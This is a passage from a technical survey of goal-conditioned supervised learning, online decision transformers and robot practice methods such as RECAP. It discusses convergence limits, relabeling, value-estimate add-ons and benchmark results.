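If the system pursues a single goal on every attempt, there are no policies to average, and the convergence proofs of the previous section apply. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that someone who cares about one outcome can use this by having the system collect new data only while pursuing that outcome, though it may still learn from relabeled attempts.

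Upside-down reinforcement learning comes close to this when it stores only its best attempts. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a task in which the return is either 0 or 1 and every command concerns the rest of the attempt. The store gradually fills with attempts in which the system was told to get a return of 1 and did, and the method becomes reward-weighted regression. The paper also describes a task where storing the best attempts hurts performance. If very high returns are rare even with the best play, and trying for them often ends badly, the system keeps trying for them and neglects moderate returns that it could obtain reliably.

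For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose a correction called normalization. It trains a second network on the same attempts without showing it any goal, so that this network learns the averaged policy $\bar\pi$. Dividing the relabeled policy by $\bar\pi$ leaves a ratio proportional to $\bar Q$, and the method multiplies the old policy for that goal by this ratio:

$$\pi_{\text{corrected}}(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

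In the button example, the ratio favors green by 0.4 to 0.3 when the user asks for B. The odds of green therefore grow by a third each round, as in the right-hand columns of the table, and success at B approaches its maximum of 40%.

In tasks with several steps, a form of the later-moves limit also applies, because the ratio measures how well an action works if the *averaged* policy makes the later moves. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues discard any relabeled attempt whose probability differs greatly between the policies for the commanded and reached goals. If these probabilities may differ by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the result is within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best value, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $180\,\varepsilon$, so the bound is informative only if the method discards nearly every attempt that reached a goal by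 a route the policy for that goal would not take. Their main experiments did not discard these attempts.

Averaging has no effect when different goals lead the policy into different situations, and when goals call for similar actions, pooling the data makes the estimates more reliable. Averaging hurts when goals call for different actions in the same situation, especially if the user requests some goals much more often than others. In a small maze where the system pursued one goal nine times as often as the other, uncorrected relabeling never learned a good route to the rarer goal, while the corrected method learned near-optimal routes to both.

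On the benchmark tasks from the GCSL paper, the correction produced a median improvement of only 3%. The median improvement was 62% when Eysenbach and colleagues restricted the range of goals, and 149% when they used data in which 95% of the actions were deliberately poor. The latter experiment used a fixed dataset, so it did not test the loop. They suggest that the original benchmark may have been accidentally easy because its goals and actions were spread almost evenly.

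### How much randomness it takes

Štrupl and colleagues (2022) generalize the lever example. They consider a situation, one step before the end, in which two goals call for entirely different actions but every action has some chance of reaching either goal. They prove that repeated relabeling then cannot converge to the best policy for both goals.

Each new policy is the averaged policy multiplied by each action's chance of success, and the ratio between those chances is limited because every action has some chance of succeeding. For the new policy to almost always choose the right action for one goal, the averaged policy would already have to favor that action overwhelmingly. It would have to favor a different action just as overwhelmingly for the other goal, and it cannot do both. The trained policy therefore responds too weakly to the goal it is given.

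The size of the loss depends on how random the environment is. In the lever example, we can calculate it exactly for any level of lever reliability.

| How often a lever turns on its own light | Best possible success rate | Success rate after any number of GCSL rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The loss is largest at 75% and nearly disappears as the levers become fully reliable. The 2025 paper by Štrupl and colleagues proves more generally that, in an environment without randomness, one round is enough to reach an optimal policy if the starting policy tries every action, and later rounds keep it optimal. If the environment is only slightly random, the success rate after any fixed number of rounds stays close to the best possible. This helps explain why GCSL and upside-down reinforcement learning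 did well on simulated robots and games, where actions usually have the same effect each time.

For a loop that runs indefinitely, the researchers could prove this result only in special cases, such as when the nearby environment without randomness has just one optimal policy. They also give examples of more random environments in which a tiny change in the probabilities makes the success rate jump. Their theorems show that repeating the loop does little harm near determinism, but not that it helps. The theorems assume unlimited data, so they leave out the gathering of new experience, which seems to have been the loop's main benefit in the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues.

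The 2025 paper also analyzes a regularized loop, which mixes each new policy with a small share of uniformly random actions. The long-run analysis of this version needs none of the special conditions. Mixing keeps any action's probability from falling to zero, but it does not undo the averaging. If we mix 10% random presses into the button example, the share of green presses settles at about 19% instead of falling to zero, and success at B settles at about 32%, still below the random policy's 35%.

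### Learning from the goals it missed

Relabeling also discards the fact that an attempt missed its commanded goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) restores this information. Its network estimates the chance that each action will lead to an outcome near a given goal, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. In training, an attempt's actions count as successes for the goals it reached, as in GCSL, but for the commanded goal they count as successes only to the extent that the attempt ended near it.

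The method needs a way to judge what counts as nearby. Straight-line distance can mislead, since two points on either side of a wall may be a long walk apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore train another network to recognize pairs of situations that occurred within a few steps of each other in the same attempt. The method needs no reward function, but it is no longer pure imitation, because the main network now estimates something close to a Q-value.

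They separated the two kinds of feedback in a navigation task with an obstacle, where training began without a set of random attempts. A policy that learned only from the goals it reached got stuck. One that learned only from its commanded goals improved slowly, and combining the two worked best. Early in training, most of the learning signal came from relabeled goals, but the share from commanded goals grew as the policy improved.

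The clearest evidence comes from a test that first trained each policy briefly to move right, whatever its goal. GCSL never recovered. It went right even when commanded to go left, relabeling turned those attempts into successful examples of going right, and cloning them made the policy more likely to go right again. This is another case of the missing-actions limit, since the data contained almost no movement to the left. The new method recovered almost completely, because each failed attempt to go left lowered its estimate for moving right.

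Contrastive goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a rival method that never uses the commanded goal, also recovered from the bad start. It learns by comparing the situations an attempt reached with situations from other attempts. So a system may not need to learn from its missed goals, as long as it has some other evidence about what its actions fail to achieve.

Zhang and colleagues also moved all the goals to the opposite room of a four-room maze partway through training. The new method recovered its earlier accuracy, while GCSL had the worst results throughout. In a simulated object-pushing task, the new method was the only one of six that learned reliably.

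All these tests took place in simulation, mostly on simple navigation tasks. Randomness remains a difficulty because a missed goal could mean that the action was wrong, the goal was impossible, or a good action failed by chance. When the researchers replaced 7.5% of the actions in a navigation task with random ones, even the new method barely improved during training.

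## Online decision transformers: requesting a high return and retraining

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) adds a relabeling loop like the one in upside-down reinforcement learning to the offline Decision Transformer, but every update is still supervised prediction.

### How the loop works

1. **Pretrain.** The model trains on recorded attempts as the offline Decision Transformer does, but it outputs a bell curve over actions instead of a single action, so it can try different ones.
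2. **Fill a buffer.** The system stores the dataset's highest-return trajectories, 1,000 of them in the walking and running tasks.
3. **Request and act.** The system requests twice an expert's return and completes one attempt, drawing each action at random from the model's bell curve.
4. **Replace.** The new attempt enters the buffer and the oldest one leaves.
5. **Relabel and train.** The system labels each attempt with the returns-to-go it achieved, makes 300 training updates on random segments from the buffer, and goes back to step 3.

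In Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops forward, the requested return is 7,200. An attempt that earns 2,000 gets the label 2,000. After the buffer's initial selection, nothing filters out poor attempts.

Imitation tends to narrow the bell curves, which would end exploration. Zheng and colleagues therefore set a floor under the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its choices are. For segments of $K$ steps, training solves

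$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s, g)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s, g))\big] \ge \beta,$$

where $s$ and $g$ stand for the recent situations and returns-to-go, $H$ is entropy and $\beta$ is the floor. In practice, training adds a bonus for entropy and raises the bonus when entropy falls below the floor. Because the floor applies to the average over 20 steps, the policy can be precise where a mistake would be costly and vary its actions elsewhere.

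### What online training gained

Zheng and colleagues tested the Online Decision Transformer (ODT) on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded attempts at simulated tasks. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The "medium" data come from a policy trained to about a third of expert performance, and the "replay" data are the attempts such a policy made while learning. The table compares ODT with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns Q-values from the data. The "after" columns give scores after 200,000 steps of online practice.

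| Task and data | Offline Decision Transformer | ODT before | ODT after | IQL before | IQL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 61.0 | 67.0 | 97.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| Hopper, replay | 62.8 | 86.6 | 88.9 | 92.1 | 96.2 |
| Walker, medium | 72.0 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Walker, replay | 42.5 | 68.9 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 70.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.4 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
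| HalfCheetah, replay | 35.9 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Ant, medium | 93.6 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 99.9 | 100.9 |
| Ant, replay | 89.1 | 86.6 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Ant in a small maze | 53.3 | 53.1 | 88.5 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| Same maze, varied starts and goals | 52.5 | 50.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 56.8 |

On the first eight datasets, ODT gained about nine times as much from practice as IQL did, though more than 60% of ODT's total gain came from one dataset, Hopper medium. IQL started higher, and the two finished almost level, with ODT averaging 75.6 and IQL 74.7.

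ODT hardly improved on HalfCheetah, although there was room to. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that learned from scratch, reached 55.7 on that robot with the same amount of practice, but it did much worse than ODT on the other three.

On Hopper, the loop needed both bell-curve outputs and relabeling. When Zheng and colleagues ran it with a model that outputs a single action, as the original Decision Transformer does, a small version began to decline after 600,000 online steps. A large version improved, then quickly got worse and fluctuated. Models that output a bell curve over actions stayed stable. Without relabeling, ODT soon stopped improving at a poor level. That version learns to associate mediocre attempts with a return of 7,200.

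Online training also changed how the model responded to requests. After pretraining on the medium Hopper data, its actual return rose with the requested return up to about 0.85 on a normalized scale. After online training, the actual return leveled off at a request of about 0.1, so requesting a low return produced nearly the same result as requesting a high one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the new data, which all comes from the policy that answers the highest request. Relabeling teaches the model to repeat that policy's actions under whatever return each attempt earned, so the model becomes close to a single high-scoring policy. This does not always happen, since the upside-down reinforcement learning policy for Lunar Lander still followed low requests after training.

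### Requesting a return that nobody has achieved

No attempt at Hopper earns a return of 7,200, so no relabeled example carries that label. When asked for 7,200, the model extrapolates from lower returns, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective does not constrain what the model does there.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* that, under the usual procedure, a model asked for a return found in the data can at best match the best recorded trajectory. They propose requesting, at every step, the highest return-to-go that the data contain for the current situation. The model can then begin with one trajectory and switch to a better continuation from another.

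A very high request can still improve a policy under the right conditions. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, describe an idealized case. Suppose the return after each action follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the action's Q-value and falls off exponentially on both sides, with the same width $\sigma$ for every action. For any request $R$ above the Q-values of two actions $a$ and $b$, conditioning on $R$ multiplies the odds of $a$ against $b$ by

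$$\frac{e^{-(R - Q_a)/\sigma}}{e^{-(R - Q_b)/\sigma}} = e^{(Q_a - Q_b)/\sigma}.$$

The request cancels out, so every sufficiently high request favors the better action to the same degree. This matches AWAC, an established reinforcement-learning method that imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their advantage. If the widths differ, the request no longer cancels, and high requests favor the action with more variable returns, which is the selection for luck that Russo and others describe.

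The formula assumes that the model accurately estimates how likely each action is to produce a return of $R$. Without training examples whose returns are near $R$, the network has to extrapolate, and its output may not depend on the requested return at all. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) requested returns across the whole range from several offline models. On HalfCheetah, many of the models behaved almost the same whatever return was requested.

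### A one-step example of a stall

Yan and colleagues constructed a task in which ODT never improves. There is one situation, and the policy chooses one number $a$ between −1 and 1. The reward is

$$r(a) = \begin{cases} (a+1)^2 & \text{if } a \le 0, \\ 1 - 2a & \text{if } a > 0, \end{cases}$$

so the best action is 0, which earns 1. The dataset contains 100 actions between −1 and −0.95 and 28 between 0.5 and 1. (The paper prints the first range as −1 to 0.95, evidently a missing minus sign, because that range would include the peak.) The best recorded action earns only 0.0025.

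A return-conditioned model learns this relation backward, from the return to the action:

| Return | Action in the data |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1 |
| just below 0 | just above 0.5 |
| 0.0004 | −0.98 |
| 0.0025 | −0.95 |
| 1 | none |

The system then requests a return of 1. As the return passes zero, the recorded action drops from about 0.5 to about −1, and a network that has fitted this drop will probably output an action near −1 when the requested return is 1. The exploration noise is at most 0.01 in either direction, so the new attempts stay close to that action and earn almost nothing. After relabeling, they match what the model had already learned about tiny returns and provide no information about how to earn 1.

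In the notation of Yan and colleagues, the model learns $\partial a / \partial R$, how the action varies with the requested return, but improvement requires $\partial R / \partial a$, how the return varies with the action. The same data supply this second quantity. The reward's slope is $2(a+1) = 0.1$ at $a = -0.95$ and −2 at $a = 0.5$, so increasing the action from −0.95 or decreasing it from 0.5 moves it toward the peak. DDPG, a reinforcement-learning method that fits a Q-function and moves the action up its slope, quickly found the peak, both alone and combined with ODT.

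The first quantity does not generally determine the second. For instance, a return of 0.25 could come from an action of −0.5 or 0.375. For a robot with many joints, a single number gives even less information about which joint to move.

The stall comes from the relabeling, not from imitation itself. If the system instead weighted each new action by its reward, as reward-weighted regression does, and refitted the average action exactly after every round, it would eventually improve. Starting at −0.95 with the same small noise, the average would rise by about 0.0013 in the first round and get near the peak after roughly 7,500 rounds, because −0.94 earns slightly more than −0.96 and therefore gets more weight. With relabeling, the model learns the two actions under different returns and favors neither when the requested return is 1.

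Raising the request gradually, so that the model would only ever extrapolate a little, did not help when Yan and colleagues tried it on tasks with a simulated robot hand. Zheng and colleagues had earlier tried tying the request to the returns in the buffer on Hopper, and it did worse than a fixed request for twice the expert's return. Letting an expert policy begin each attempt did not always help either, and ODT still failed to learn to hammer a nail.

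Yan and colleagues also give a general argument that high requests hurt, based on a bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues:

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average achieved return} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon$ measures the environment's randomness, and $\alpha$ is the chance that the data-generating policy earns the requested return. Returns far above average are rare, so $1/\alpha$ grows faster than in proportion to the request, which loosens the bound on the shortfall. Yan and colleagues infer that the achieved return must fall, but a looser bound only allows a larger shortfall. The bound also requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, so it does not apply to the one-step example, where the data never contain a return of 1, or to any request beyond what the environment allows, including 7,200 on Hopper. The one-step example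 supports their explanation better than the bound does.

### Adding a value estimate

The remedy proposed by Yan and colleagues is to keep ODT's supervised loss and add a small term from TD3, a more stable relative of DDPG. TD3 trains two networks to estimate Q-values and uses the lower estimate as the basis for further learning, which limits overoptimism. For each step, the policy then minimizes

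$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 - 0.1\, Q(s, \hat a),$$

where $a$ is the recorded action and $\hat a$ is the model's prediction. The first term pulls the prediction toward the recorded action, and the second pushes it toward actions with higher estimated value. The extra networks add about 20% to the training time.

The table shows average scores after online practice. The middle column uses the TD3 term without the supervised loss during practice.

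| Tasks | ODT | TD3 term only | ODT with TD3 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, medium and replay data (8 datasets) | 73.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| Walking and running, random data (4 datasets) | 17.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| Robot hand (12 datasets) | 38.7 | 31.9 | 87.8 |
| Ant in small and medium mazes (4 datasets) | 4.0 | 29.1 | 93.2 |

The value estimate helped most on walking and running when the original data came from random actions. The supervised loss added little on those tasks but was essential for the robot hand, where practice with the TD3 term alone lowered the average score by 30 points. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to the policy forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. Practice with both terms raised the score by 33 points, compared with 4 for plain ODT.

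The maze results probably exaggerate the gain. Yan and colleagues report a score of 15.9 for plain ODT in the simplest maze, where Zheng and colleagues had reported 88.5. Yan and colleagues changed the rewards for these tasks by subtracting 1 at every step, which may have hurt ODT's performance.

Value estimates can also make a model less or more responsive to requests, depending on how they are used. Yang and Zhang measured the typical gap between requested and achieved scores on nine offline datasets and found 21 points for the Decision Transformer and 34 for QT, a version that pushes actions toward higher Q-values. QT scored better when asked for a high return, but it tended to pursue a high return whatever the request. Yang and Zhang instead used a Q-function to penalize the model only when a higher request led to an action with a lower estimated value. This cut the gap to 9 points and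 gave the highest total score of the methods they compared.

### Reinforcement-learning gradients alone

*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) drops the supervised loss during online practice. It adapts GRPO, which samples a group of attempts, compares each with the group's average, and makes the better ones more likely. Yan and colleagues had already tried PPO, a related algorithm, on decision transformers without success. Luo and Zhu attribute that failure to relabeling.

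Both algorithms take several training steps on the same attempts, so they must correct for the fact that an older version of the policy produced them. They do this with the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)},$$

where $g$ is the requested return. Relabeling replaces the $g$ that the policy acted on with the return it achieved, so the denominator is no longer the probability with which the policy chose the action. Suppose the old policy takes an action half the time when asked for 7,200, but 1% of the time when asked for 2,000. If the attempt earns 2,000 and the system relabels it, the correction treats a common action as a rare one and gives it 50 times too much weight. When Luo and Zhu kept relabeling, the ratios became highly unstable. Hopper improved briefly and then collapsed, and a door-opening task did not improve at all.

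Removing relabeling was necessary but not sufficient. With whole attempts as the unit of comparison, their method failed to learn on Ant, because a single score for a long attempt says little about which actions mattered. They therefore return the simulator to the same state several times and make a short attempt from it each time. They then continue each attempt for another 30 to 400 steps to see how it turns out. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

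$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. All of them start from the same state, so differences in reward reflect differences in action, apart from chance. This is a direct measurement of how the return varies with the action, the quantity missing from ODT. The method also starts more of these comparisons in states where the policy is unsure what to do.

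Luo and Zhu report these average scores, each based on three runs per dataset:

| Tasks | Before practice | ODT | ODT with TD3 term | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, random data | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Walking and running, medium and replay data | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Robot hand | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
| Ant in a small maze | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

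GRPO had the best average for two of the four groups and was close to the best in the others. PPO succeeded on some tasks and failed completely on others, including one version of the maze. On the robot hand, ODT ended up performing worse than the pretrained model.

In this comparison, the new methods had the advantage of several to tens of times as much interaction with the environment as ODT and the TD3 version, though they used far fewer training updates. GRPO in its main form also needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state. Luo and Zhu also tried replacing these resets with a learned Q-function. That version performed well in their test, but it brings back the value estimate.

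Later work in 2026 has not settled on using reinforcement-learning gradients alone. *Hybrid Offline-Online Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Wireless Resource Management* (2026) keeps the supervised loss and adds a learned value estimate to improve beyond the dataset. *OnDeFog* (2026), which deals with control when some observations don't arrive, still builds on the original ODT loop. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the balance between supervised relabeling and reinforcement-learning gradients as an open issue.

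### Which limits needed more than retraining

Supervised retraining got past the average-skill limit when the data already contained fairly good attempts. The medium Hopper data have an average score of 44, and the model scored 67 after pretraining and 97.5 after online practice. Attempts in Hopper's replay data vary much more in quality and average 15. On these data, the model scored 87 after pretraining and practice added only two points, so most of the gain came from conditioning on a high return, before the loop began.

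The evidence on the later-moves limit is weaker. Yang and Zhang report that in the medium-sized mazes, the offline Decision Transformer scores below 5, while IQL scores about 70 from the same data. The data must therefore contain the necessary moves, and the difficulty is combining them. In theory, repeating the loop should solve this, but Yan and colleagues found that plain ODT still scored zero in these mazes after online practice, while the version with the TD3 term scored 96 or more. Their ODT also did unusually badly in the simplest maze, so its failure in the medium-sized ones may partly reflect their setup.

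Supervised retraining was clearly not enough to find the actions missing from the data. Random data contain almost no sustained walking or running, and ODT rarely improved much on that starting point. The successful methods estimated which changes to an action would raise the return, tried those changes, and used the results to correct their estimates.

No single value estimate worked on every task. The TD3 version scored zero in the largest mazes, where Yan and colleagues got much better results by using IQL to supply the gradients. But the IQL version made little progress on Hopper from random data. Yan and colleagues suggest that IQL makes better use of recorded attempts because it avoids unfamiliar actions, and that avoiding them also makes it worse at exploring.

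## Robots trained on their own practice

The strongest method in the previous section needed a simulator that could return to an exact earlier state. A physical robot cannot do that, and each attempt takes time and often requires a person to reset the scene. Two research teams still improved robots through practice by training a network to estimate how close the robot was to finishing its task. One team used the estimate to choose which actions to imitate, and the other used it as the reward in a policy gradient.

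Both teams started with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Engineers usually train a VLA by cloning demonstrations by people steering the robot remotely. *π\*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's announcement of its new model, explains why this rarely makes a robot reliable. A small slip, such as gripping an object at the wrong angle, puts the robot in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake. A cloned robot can therefore do worse than the people it copies, and practice might only raise it to their level.

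### RECAP: asking for better-than-expected actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method behind that model, which they call RECAP. They used it to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. Each round has four steps:

1. **Practice.** The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over when the robot is going wrong and shows it how to recover.
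2. **Estimate.** A second network, the value model, learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success. It expresses this as a negative number, and a failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
3. **Label.** The system marks each recorded action as better or worse than expected.
4. **Clone.** The policy trains on all the data to predict each action from the situation and the label. When the robot acts, it always receives the "better" label.

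The label depends on an estimate of the advantage, which compares the value model's predictions 50 steps apart. Each step costs 1, so in the middle of an attempt

$$A(s_t, a_t) = -50 + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the value model predicts that 600 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 530. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction is still 600, the advantage is −50.

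The policy receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10%. They always labeled an expert's corrections positive, regardless of the value model's estimate.

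RECAP therefore imitates selected actions rather than using a policy gradient. Unlike filtered cloning, it can learn from a good grasp in an attempt that later failed, and it can label a clumsy grasp negative even if the attempt succeeded.

### Advantage instead of return

A decision transformer's return label mixes the quality of an action with the difficulty of the situation and later luck. An advantage label measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the value model predicted for the same situation. With advantage labels, the user also doesn't have to guess an achievable return, because positive labels always occur in the data.

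However, advantage labels depend on the value model, so a low estimate can rule out the better route, as in the commute example. In the newcomers' records, the chance of arriving on time is 0.4 from the front door, 0.6 from the bus and 0.2 from the junction. If we look one step ahead and use a threshold of zero, every bus choice gets a positive label and every train choice a negative one. The new policy always takes the bus and arrives on time 60% of the time. It never visits the junction again, so further rounds can't correct the low estimate. Success conditioning reduces the train's share at first but doesn't eliminate it, and eventually reaches 80%.

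If the label instead covers the rest of the journey, it is positive for exactly the journeys that arrive on time, and the method becomes success conditioning. RECAP's labels cover the rest of the task during its initial training on many tasks, but only the next 50 steps during practice. The shorter window removes much of the luck from the labels but makes the later-moves limit more serious. The value model is also trained on the demonstrations and data from every earlier version of the policy, so its estimates can lag behind the robot's current skill. Human corrections can help, because an expert can demonstrate an option that the value model underrates.

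### What RECAP's rounds achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares each final policy with its starting policy, which they had fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task before practice began.

| Task | Practice attempts | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, all without help | Up 50% over two rounds | Above 90% after round one, with little change after that |
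| Box assembly | 600 without help and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Fell in round one, doubled in round two | Rose in both rounds, to about 90% for folding and for labeling the box |
| Espresso | 414 without help and 429 with corrections, in one round | More than doubled | Above 90%, with failures at least halved |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 without help and 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90%, with failures at least halved |

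The two-round results show that repeating the practice can help, though not steadily. In box assembly, the robot was slower after the first round, and the benefit appeared only after the second.

RECAP restarts each round from the general pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found reduced drift. It also keeps all its data, including the original demonstrations. The file-cleaning models that collapsed restarted every round too, but they kept successes from only a few recent rounds.

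The researchers also trained on the T-shirt data with two other methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which weights actions by advantage instead of reward, reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot was much slower than with RECAP. PPO was stable only when each update was very small, and it also fell far short of RECAP. These results don't show that imitation beats policy gradients in general, because PPO works best on fresh attempts and here it was trained on a fixed collection. Advantage-weighted regression also started from a different pretrained model, one trained without advantage labels.

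The T-shirt experiment most clearly separates the effect of practice from that of human corrections, because the robot practiced without corrections. People still judged the attempts and reset the scene, but the 50% gain came from the robot's own actions. The conference version of *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) adds a test on the same task in which training without the autonomous attempts gave worse results. According to the paper, the relative value of practice and corrections varies by task, and using both generally works best. It doesn't report enough to separate their effects for boxes, espresso and varied laundry.

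In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without any corrections, but the 2025 appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the result is weak evidence that the robot can improve through practice alone.

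The robot clearly became faster and more reliable than the cloned policy, and it once made espresso for 13 hours straight. But we can't tell whether it beat its demonstrators, because Amin and colleagues report no human success rate or speed on these tasks. They do mention that corrections became difficult on the T-shirt task as the robot's speed approached the expert's, which suggests near-human speed on that task. In its announcement, the company says only that robots might eventually reach superhuman performance.

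### A robot that scores itself

RECAP needs a person to judge every attempt. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations to predict the next action and the number of steps left before the robot reaches its goal. They then used a frozen copy of the model to judge another copy as it practiced.

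If $d(s,g)$ is the judge's estimate of the steps left to goal $g$, the reward for one step is

$$r_t = d(s_t, g) - d(s_{t+1}, g).$$

If the robot moves a block so that the estimate falls from 30 steps to 27, it earns 3 points. If it then knocks the block away and the estimate rises from 27 to 35, it loses 8 points. When the estimate falls close to zero, the judge labels the attempt a success and the attempt ends.

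The policy learns through REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, and only the judge's estimates still come from imitation. The system adds up the rewards that follow each action, with each further step counting 10% less, and changes the action's probability in proportion to the total, so a negative total makes the action less likely. After 16 updates, the system discards the data and collects more.

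| Task | Success before practice | Success after | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing one block to another, real robots | 62–63% | 87–88% | About 20 hours on three or four robots |
| Pushing a banana, real robots | 63% | 85% | About 8 hours on two robots |
| Block pushing in simulation, after training on real robots | 22% | 59% | 3% as many episodes as the full simulated demonstration set |

The block-pushing robots gained about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points per robot-hour, and the banana-pushing robots gained about 1.4. The banana policy had already practiced with blocks, which may have helped.

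On the real block task, adding more demonstrations barely helped. Policies trained on 20% and 80% of the dataset both succeeded 62–63% of the time before practice. Practice raised that by about 25 percentage points, using only 3% as many block-to-block episodes as the full dataset contains. One person watched all the robots and reset them when blocks fell off the table or needed shuffling. Nobody corrected the robots' actions or told them whether they had succeeded, so nearly all of the improvement came from the loop.

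The demonstrations contained no bananas, which tend to spin when the robot pushes them in the wrong place. During practice, the robot learned to push a banana at the middle or the tips. The strategy was new, but the individual movements were familiar, because the robot could only move its arm across a flat table and had already done so in every direction. It also succeeded 63% of the time before practicing with the banana. The robot therefore did not have to discover movements that its starting policy would almost never produce.

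Ghasemipour and colleagues directly show a policy outperforming its demonstrator only in a simple simulation. The demonstrator visited five unnecessary waypoints before heading to the goal. The cloned policy copied the detours, while the policy that practiced took a nearly direct route. For the real robots, they compare practice with cloning but not with human performance.

### The limits of a frozen judge

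The judge estimates how long the *demonstrators* would have taken from each situation, and it doesn't learn from the robot's progress. Ghasemipour and colleagues present this as an advantage because it keeps the robot in situations that the demonstrators handled well. The same design can also bring back the later-moves limit.

In the commute example, suppose the judge scores progress by the newcomers' chance of arriving on time. Taking the train gives a reward of -0.2, and boarding the express later at the junction gives 0.6. Taking the bus gives 0.2 immediately. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, the train has the higher total reward only when the traveler reaches the junction within three steps. When the ride is longer, the policy gradient favors the bus, even if the traveler always boards the express.

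The judge can also lack important information. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers added a reward from the simulator. They also found that training for too long could reduce the success rate, and they suggest the policy may over-optimize the judge's reward. A developer therefore needs a separate measure of success to know when to stop training.

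The judge's general knowledge mattered too. When Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the judge with a version that had not been trained on images and text together, practice helped much less. Policies that started from 20% of the simulated demonstrations and practiced with the original judge ended up performing better than policies that started from 80% and used the weaker one.

### Tests by other groups in 2026

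Other groups have tried RECAP, but none of the tests described here repeats the original experiments. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official code and trained models were not available at submission. It used an open-source reproduction and tested only the part that learns from a fixed dataset. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, ran a single round of its own adaptation of RECAP.

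Two comparisons in simulation give weaker results than the original paper. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) trained a robot arm to play chess and gave each method 1,000 of the policy's own attempts. *SimPT* (2026) compared methods on seven tasks.

| Training | Chess robot | SimPT tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% | 67.3% |
| Filtered cloning | 32.9% | not tested |
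| RECAP | 30.0% | 66.6% or 76.5%, depending on how the researchers collected the data |
| RECAP with coached attempts | 34.7% | not tested |
| Cloning expert corrections | not tested | 82.1% |

Each chess score comes from 1,000 trials, so a difference of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. Only RECAP with coaching beat plain cloning by more than that, and its lead is less convincing because it was the best of several variants. Adding demonstrations helped the chess robot more. In a separate set of runs, increasing them from 1,000 to about 3,200 raised success from 31.7% to 39.7%.

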